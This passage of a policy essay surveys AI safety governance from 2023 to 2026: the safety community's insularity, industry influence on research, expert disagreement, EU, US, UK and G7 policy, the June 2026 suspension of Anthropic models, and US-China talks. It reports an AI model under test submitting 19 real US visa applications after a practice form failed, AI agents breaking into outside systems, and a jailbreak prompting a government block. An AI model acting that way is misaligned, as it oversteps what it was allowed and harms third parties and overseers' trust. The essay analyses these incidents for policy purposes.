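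But a government with the political will to act can achieve little if nobody knows what it should do. DNA screening is well understood, but nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a highly capable AI system would resist human control. A government determined to require such a test would have to wait for researchers to invent it.

Researchers have also sometimes had influence without a large public following. Belfield records that the AI community had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies by early 2020. The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote ethics guidelines, and Commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that the EU's planned AI law would build on them. This is only a partial answer to Leicht, because the group's advice became so influential only once the Commission wanted a law and could propose one.

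### A small and like-minded community

Leicht blames some of this political weakness on an early decision by AI safety advocates to be an elite movement, with little to say to the general public. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied how that movement develops and sustains itself. Their study is an ethnography, an attempt to understand a group by looking closely at what its members do. They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

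They found that building the community and producing its knowledge support each other. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, take advice about which job would do the most good, join an AI company, and later read and discuss safety research on the same forum. Many members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use people's money and careers to do as much good as possible, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so a government that consults all three may hear the same opinion from each and mistake it for independent agreement.

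Money has also helped to hold the community together. In 2022 a fund connected to the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of its projects, until his business went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that another funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism comes from inside the community. The article also reports that one group of researchers has warned that people who study "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, may repeat the mistakes of scientists who taught language to apes 50 years ago. Researchers who expect to find rogue behaviour may see it in ambiguous evidence.

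None of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study rival groups in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. But they do show that officials should not simply count how many experts agree, because ten experts who read the same forum and apply to the same funder provide less evidence than ten who reached their views separately.

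*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) responds directly to the ethnography, which Navaie takes to show that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a lot of influence on policy. He proposes a code of eight principles that would let outsiders check the community's claims. Researchers would register their hypotheses before an experiment, publish their failures, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details, but would have to say what they had withheld and why. To discourage token compliance, journals and funders would pick papers at random for inspection.

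Navaie examined ten papers as a first test of current practice. Nine discussed uncertainty or remaining risks in some detail, four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie judged all ten papers himself, though he plans a larger study with a second judge. He acknowledges that independent replication is uncommon throughout AI research, so insularity may not explain its absence here.

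The code is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that papers which follow it are more reliable. If it works, it will make the community's findings easier to check, but it will not change who chooses the research questions. Researchers who all worry about loss of control could do excellent work on that problem and still miss other risks.

### What universities need from companies

Moving more AI safety research into ordinary universities might make it less insular, because academics have to convince reviewers they have never met. But universities depend heavily on AI companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) measured this dependence in "The growing influence of industry in AI research", published in *Science*. About 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The share of papers at leading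 AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

Pay explains some of this. Transformer reports that the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Computing power is an even bigger obstacle. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to the same article. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened fully that year, has about 5,400, which many research groups share.

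Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. This pressure is easiest to see inside companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. If someone that famous felt he had to leave first, a junior researcher who hopes for a job at Google has a stronger reason to be careful.

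However, these figures show that companies could influence academics, not how often they do. Finding that out would require comparing the conclusions of researchers who take company money with those of similar researchers who do not. A lack of computing power also limits safety research less than it limits building AI, because testing an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

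Governments could reduce academics' dependence on AI companies by paying for computers and requiring companies to give academics access to their models. Universities would then depend more on governments, which would be an improvement in most cases because a government usually has less reason than a company to hide a product's faults. It would help less in a country that regards one AI company as its national champion.

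### Why experts disagree

Even experts with no conflict of interest give governments very different advice. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), so ministers can choose whichever estimate suits them.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who work on AI to find out what explains such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, and analysed 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four general machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Each person then read a short text chosen at random, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary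 news article, and rated the statements again.

Respondents seemed to picture AI in two ways. Some saw it as a tool that people can control, and they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and to want advanced AI sooner. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. Those who saw it as a tool generally knew less about AI safety research. For example, among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

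Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, experts should come closer together as they learn more. But there are reasons for doubt:

- Reading a warning made no clear difference to people's opinions. The texts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past that stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.
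- The connection between knowledge and concern is weak. How well people knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like their own survival, explains only about 5% of the variation in whether they thought catastrophic risks overstated.
- Concern may lead to knowledge. People who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms.
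- About nine in ten people did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in safety. Most of the few safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

The survey is better evidence that experts can take the danger seriously even when they disagree about its size. In it, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. A government could therefore find wide support among experts for studying a risk that many of them think is exaggerated.

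Public disagreement can still do experts a lot of harm. Stix and Maas (2021) give the example of nanotechnology in *Bridging the Gap*, where a 2003 dispute between two well-known scientists turned into a caricature of the whole field. They think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. A historical study quoted in the discussion below Leicht's essay describes something similar in the American debate over the 1963 test ban. Supporters of the ban relied on their scientific authority, but equally qualified scientists doubted it would work. This weakened both the treaty and the public's image of scientists as objective.

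However, governments can act even when experts disagree. The economists who set interest rates at the Bank of England are often split, as their published votes show, but they can still set a rate because they decide by majority vote. AI researchers have no such rule, so a politician who wants to do nothing can wait for them to agree.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Researchers disagree most bitterly over which harms deserve attention. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied, "Once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." Silva (2026) quotes this with disapproval in *Whose Safety?*. People who study discrimination and surveillance fear that governments will reason as Tegmark did.

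The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this fear in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants also worried much more about present harms than about existential ones.

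This is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes the public forget about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a minister who spends an afternoon on loss of control cannot spend it on discrimination in hiring, and a testing institute has to divide its staff between the two. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read headlines, whereas lobbyists and advisers may try to influence a government for years.

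AI research has shifted towards safety in the narrow sense. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers that mentioned such harm.

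These figures do not show that safety research has displaced ethics research. The ten conferences published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers could have grown even if the number of safety papers grew faster. The gap between the two fields is also partly due to Silva's definitions. She put each paper in a single category and defined ethics to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would not normally count as safety.

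Silva's evidence about company policies is more worrying for people concerned with present harms. Leading developers publish frameworks in which they state which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no equivalent trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Governments that build on these frameworks could inherit the gap. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that work on artificial general intelligence receives far more money than work on AI's everyday harms, though she gives no figures.

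Governments can sometimes address both discrimination and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act bans some discriminatory uses of AI and requires developers of the most powerful models to manage catastrophic risks. Britain dropped bias from its AI institute's work and kept its research on weapons, but ministers may have wanted to avoid a politically awkward subject regardless of warnings about extinction. To test whether attention to one kind of harm crowds out the other, someone would need to track budgets, staff and laws for both over several years and see whether one falls as the other rises.

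### Experts without a mandate

A scientist may be able to estimate the chance that a new AI system will help somebody make a weapon. Whether people should accept that chance in return for better medicines is a question about values, and a scientist has no more right to answer it than anyone else. Elected politicians still make the final decision, but if experts choose which risks politicians consider, the experts have already narrowed the choice.

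Ahmed says policymakers should turn to people who study AI's social effects "equally, if not first", because technical experts often speak about effects they have never studied. That would bring in useful knowledge, but social scientists are unelected too, like technical experts.

Companies are also unelected, and they get far more of officials' time than researchers do. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. If researchers kept quiet because they had no mandate, the public would be unlikely to take their place.

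A citizens' assembly would give the public a more direct role. The organisers choose people at random to hear evidence, discuss it over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Belgium held a smaller exercise on AI in early 2024, with 60 randomly chosen people.

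AI is a harder subject for such an assembly than abortion, because members would depend more on experts for the facts. Whoever chose the speakers could influence the result, unless members could also call their own witnesses. Governments can also ignore the recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. And no national assembly can speak for people in other countries whom the same AI system might harm.

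Stix and Maas suggest that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about future ones could work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from constitutional law and describes an agreement on what to do between people who disagree about why. Such an agreement makes sense when nobody is likely to settle the underlying argument soon and a practical problem cannot wait. Stix and Maas say that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

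Both groups might support a law requiring companies to report serious AI failures, but they would still have to agree on which failures were serious, as the American and Chinese governments would with their incident channel. Stix and Maas also assume, as Cross does, that experts have more influence when they are united, and they support this with a few historical cases rather than a systematic test.

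Agreement between two groups of experts would not give either a public mandate. But if the groups disagreed about almost everything else, a minister would find it harder to dismiss a proposal they had both asked for as the concern of one small community.

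## What governments have done about AI safety, 2023 to 2026

If governments take up AI safety without outside pressure, it matters much less who should press them. Their record since 2023 is mixed. Leaders talk about danger less than they did in 2023, and no government has held back its own AI industry for more than a few weeks. But the EU and some American states have passed binding rules, and in June 2026 a US administration that had promised AI companies less regulation issued an order that led one of them to switch off its two best models.

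### From Hiroshima to Evian

The G7's code of conduct of October 2023 came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. According to Kraus, it advised developers to test their systems for biological threats, to check whether a model could copy itself, and to invest in cybersecurity and safety research. The G7 leaders' statement of June 2025 contained almost none of this. It dealt mainly with the strain that AI puts on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

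G7 leaders were still interested in technology in 2025. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) calculates that 47% of the commitments in the leaders' declarations that year concerned digital matters.

The retreat was less unusual than a comparison starting in 2023 suggests. When the G7 began discussing AI regularly, between 2016 and 2018, its leaders and ministers mostly talked about the benefits, so the 2025 statement was partly a return to that earlier emphasis. But it was less cautious than the leaders' 2018 statement, in which they promised to encourage companies to work on safety and bias.

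The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), from the June summit at Evian in France, has one paragraph on AI. The statement uses the word "safety" only in a passage about social safety nets, but in the AI paragraph the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "potential risks" from AI. They also asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share information because frontier models were improving so fast. Bitter quotes another commitment from Evian, to "impartial evaluations" of AI models and common standards for assessing them.

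By 2026 the G7 leaders were discussing the dangers of AI again, mainly to banks and computer networks, a change that a count of the word "safety" would miss. They still asked for less than in 2023, when their code of conduct told developers what to do. At the Evian summit in 2026, they mostly told officials to continue their discussions.

Most G7 countries also had a new worry, the risk of depending on American AI. Three days before the summit, the US government had cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to such models.

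### What Britain and the United States have spent

Britain allocated £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, a large sum for such a body. The US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth as much, although Britain's money was meant to last more than one year. The British institute is still the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier AI, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

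Both governments have spent far more on getting AI built and used. In June 2025 Britain promised £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand computing power and spread the use of AI, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The following month the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, 20 times what Congress had allowed the institute for 2024.

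These comparisons need some care, because testing a model costs much less than building one and safety researchers can use a supercomputer too. More surprisingly, Britain outspent the United States, although the public-good explanation predicts that smaller countries will contribute less.

### Rules that companies must follow

The EU has the most extensive binding rules for frontier AI. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, must also test for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes, take the model off the European market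 and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules mainly burden American companies, because Europe has few frontier developers. They are therefore a smaller sacrifice for Europe than they might seem, though France's Mistral has to follow them too.

The EU has dropped or delayed other AI rules. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. They will still have some protection, because the new EU rules on defective products that apply from December 2026 cover software. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies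 needed were not ready. Kraus records that Sweden's prime minister had also wanted to pause the Act's rollout. The delay mostly affects AI safety in the wide sense, and leaves the duties on frontier models in place.

In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 stating that AI "must be safe and secure" and requiring companies to report safety tests of their largest models to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, his administration made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

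The states have partly filled the gap. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Other state laws deal with harms that count as safety issues only in the broad sense of the term. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates.

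Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that such a ban had little support on its own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an order Trump issued that December, which called for national legislation to override state laws "that stifle innovation". The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The firm also describes a bipartisan draft bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Losing the state laws might not matter much if Congress passed strong federal rules, but so far it has not passed any.

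Britain has no equivalent law. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Some British politicians have pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly.

China has had binding rules for longer than any of these. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output lawful and in line with "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment before launch. The main purpose is political control, because China's leaders take threats to the Communist Party's authority very seriously. The rules do not cover systems that a company uses only for its own research, where a loss of control over AI might begin. They still show that a government can compete hard in AI and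 make companies wait for permission to launch.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain announced its institute's new name and narrower remit three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so ministers may have wanted to please Washington. They also had domestic reasons. They were presenting AI as a source of economic growth, and they could defend an institute that fought crime more easily than one concerned with the opinions chatbots express.

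The American institute changed more in June 2025, when the Department of Commerce gave it a new mandate that included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. This was useful safety work, since many Americans could download DeepSeek's models, but it placed no burden on American companies.

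By 2026 the US government was more interested in testing American models too. On 2 June Trump signed an order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in which he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials would develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers of models above a certain threshold could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. This was voluntary, and the order ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence.

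Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), adds in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that Trump had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, which is direct evidence of rivalry.

### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

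The only detailed account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

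The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers".

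This is the closest any leading AI power has come to giving up an advantage for safety. An American product with hundreds of millions of users, by its maker's account, was unavailable for 18 days, and the US government had no promise of similar restraint from China. But officials had aimed the order at foreigners, and Americans lost access only because of a practical problem. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. When the restrictions ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

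The episode shows that, contrary to a common claim, a government can take a frontier model off the market within a day using laws it already has. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. But a government that can act this quickly without publishing its evidence can also make mistakes that nobody outside it can correct.

### Britain loses early access and regains it

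In September 2026 the British institute lost access to some of the models it was meant to test. Anthropic did not let it examine Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September. Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic released several more models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these with the British until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* attributes this to Politico's sources, who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

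The block was partial. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also relayed Anthropic's explanation that Britain had not been singled out, since nobody outside the United States had been given Mythos 5.1.

In October, the White House reversed its request that AI developers not share models, restoring UK access to new models for safety tests. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* interprets this as a softer line on international safety work. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked him how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence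 of any outcome".

Burnham's caution seems right. The British institute's work depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and those companies will listen to their own government before Britain's. A British law requiring tests before release would strengthen the institute's position, since a company could refuse only by staying out of the British market. But companies might choose to stay out, and the law would have put Britain in open conflict with Washington in September. Burnham has chosen diplomacy instead. He wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up one set of global standards for frontier AI, and plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency.

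### After the agents got out

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the most serious of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents got into outside systems during tests. A smaller case had more effect on American policy. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted real US visa applications. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

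Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate his government's AI policy. On 9 October the force announced that AI companies must disclose AI incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

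It is doubtful whether this is a rule. About a week later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials had not yet designed a process for companies to report. In mid-October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents while training AI.

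Other authorities have reporting rules with a firmer legal basis:

| Authority | What developers must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, with powers to fine since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures or kills somebody | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
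| New York, from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| US Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | None announced |

The federal demand has the least legal force of these but may have the widest scope. California's rule on loss of control would probably not have applied to a model that filed a few visa applications, because this injured nobody. Small incidents like this one are still useful warnings, because a model that looks for the real form when the practice one fails might also make a real bank transfer when a practice one fails.

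All the rules in the table share a weakness in that companies usually have to notice and report the problem themselves. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications. If it hadn't, officials would have had 20 unfinished forms and little reason to suspect an AI system. Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but for now he depends on companies to report their own problems.

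### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The American and Chinese governments were discussing AI before Trump returned to office. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

Trump and Xi took further procedural steps in September 2026, agreeing to hold regular talks and to set up the channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Before the agreement, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July.

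On 10 November Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Neither side would give up much by doing so. An American test for whether a model could escape its operators' control would make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable, and the United States would benefit if the test prevented an accident in China. Methods for testing hacking ability are harder to share, because they reveal what a country's own experts know about hacking.

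The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the understanding on military AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions it, so the public knows of it mainly from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These do not quite match, because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but be allowed under the second. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes its report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

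Udinmwen (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, and points out that neither government has explained how this understanding would work. It covers many more decisions than the one on nuclear weapons but is much less definite.

Neither government announced any limit on how capable its AI systems may become or how fast companies may improve them, and neither offered to let the other inspect anything. In the week of the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. The two armed forces have not changed course. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Kitsch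 Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep humans out of those decisions.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the understanding. Earlier in 2026 it declared the company a risk to military supply chains because Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. If the US government now intends to keep humans in charge of major attacks, it has less reason to punish a supplier for insisting on a similar limit.

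Trump told reporters after the summit that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes his condition that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". By setting a limit, he at least admitted that safety may cost something, but AI companies are now worth so much that almost any real slowdown could exceed that limit.

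### A new president, a rival or a new vocabulary

The change of American administration is the obvious explanation for the retreat of 2025. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule within hours of taking office, and the cautious G7 code was based heavily on promises that companies had made to Biden. Kraus adds that foreign leaders who had other disputes with Trump had good reason not to annoy him over AI as well.

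But Trump's election in 2024 cannot explain the whole retreat, because parts of it began earlier. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and it questioned the liability directive before he won. A bigger difficulty for this explanation is that Trump removed a duty to report safety tests in 2025 but was demanding reports of safety incidents 21 months later, with no election in between.

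Rivalry between states better explains what did not happen. Biden and Trump had very different opinions of AI safety, but both restricted China's access to chips and neither limited how fast American companies could develop AI. Rivalry also fits Trump's decision to withdraw the earlier draft of the June order to protect American competitiveness, and the absence of any real concession in Shenzhen.

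It is less accurate about countries with no serious chance of leading in frontier AI, which it predicts will be the most willing to regulate. The EU fits this prediction, but Japan doesn't, because its 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies. South Korea's law has applied since January 2026, but its fines reach only about $20,000, and Kraus quotes commentators who called it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's. Japan and South Korea may hope to attract investment, or they may be leaving regulation to larger countries, as the public-good explanation predicts.

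There is also a risk of using rivalry to explain every decision, which would make it little help in predicting the next one. Rivalry explains why Trump weakened the June order, but it could also explain why his government blocked Anthropic's models ten days later, since the block kept them from foreigners.

The switch from safety to security language best explains which work survived. Britain kept its research on weapons and dropped its research on bias. The EU kept its requirements for the most powerful models and delayed those for hiring and loans. The G7 stopped mentioning safety and gave the subject to cybersecurity experts. The visa applications were a mild case of an AI system doing something nobody had asked for, but Washington treated them as an urgent breach of national security. Researchers who wanted governments to study loss of control have got some of what they wanted, though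 governments now call it security.

They have also had to accept the secrecy of security officials. The new American tests of cyber capabilities are classified, so university scientists cannot check them. The government did not publish its reasons for blocking two models in June. The White House also briefly kept British testers away from new American models, although Britain is an ally and its testers were looking for the same dangers. Officials who treat AI safety as a matter of national security will want to see results first and may decide not to share them with other countries, as they would have good reason to do if they treated it as a scientific problem.

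The US government most likely became stricter in 2026 because the dangers had become easier to see. Models had become good enough at finding software flaws to alarm security officials, and agents had broken into real systems. This fits the rivalry explanation's prediction that governments will accept limits once they fear the danger more, although the limits so far are small.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. A reporting law with penalties would slow American companies only slightly, so even a government determined to win the AI race could support one. If the force recommends only voluntary reporting despite the incidents of 2026, the companies' influence in Washington will be a more likely explanation than the race.

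## Whether scientists' warnings have changed what governments do

Scientists had been warning about AI-assisted hacking and loss of control for years before either alarmed officials in Washington. If officials acted in 2026 only because they could see the damage, those warnings achieved little. But the warnings may have helped indirectly, because somebody had to explain to officials what the incidents meant and what they could do about them, and officials may have turned to the scientists who had given the warnings.

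The timing of government action is not enough to show whether scientists' warnings influenced it. If governments took notable steps on AI safety at random times, averaging one a month, about 95% of open letters would be followed by a step within three months, even if no official read them. Scientists also tend to publish just before large meetings, when governments were going to announce something anyway. In May 2024 the journal *Science* published a call by 25 experts for strict regulation of AI, and the next day EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, whose contents they had settled five months earlier.

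An official's own account of what changed his mind is better evidence, especially if it embarrasses him. Successive drafts of a law can show what changed after experts reported. An official text may repeat an unusual proposal or phrase from an earlier letter. None of this is conclusive, since politicians like to say that they follow the science, and a speechwriter can borrow a phrase without the government adopting the policy behind it. Minutes and internal emails would help most, but British government files normally stay closed for 20 years.

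### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed, including Elon Musk, according to Denison's *Rishi Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* (2023). No leading company paused, and no government forced one to.

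On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. The statement did not ask for a specific policy, but the Future of Life Institute (2023) quickly used it to argue for international agreements like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Sunak shared it online, adding that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Eight days after the statement came out, he announced the summit that was later held at Bletchley Park.

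Sunak had been discussing the subject before the statement appeared. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". All three men signed the statement six days later. By then, the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute already had its funding. The statement therefore cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea or led to the funding, though the pause letter may have contributed to either.

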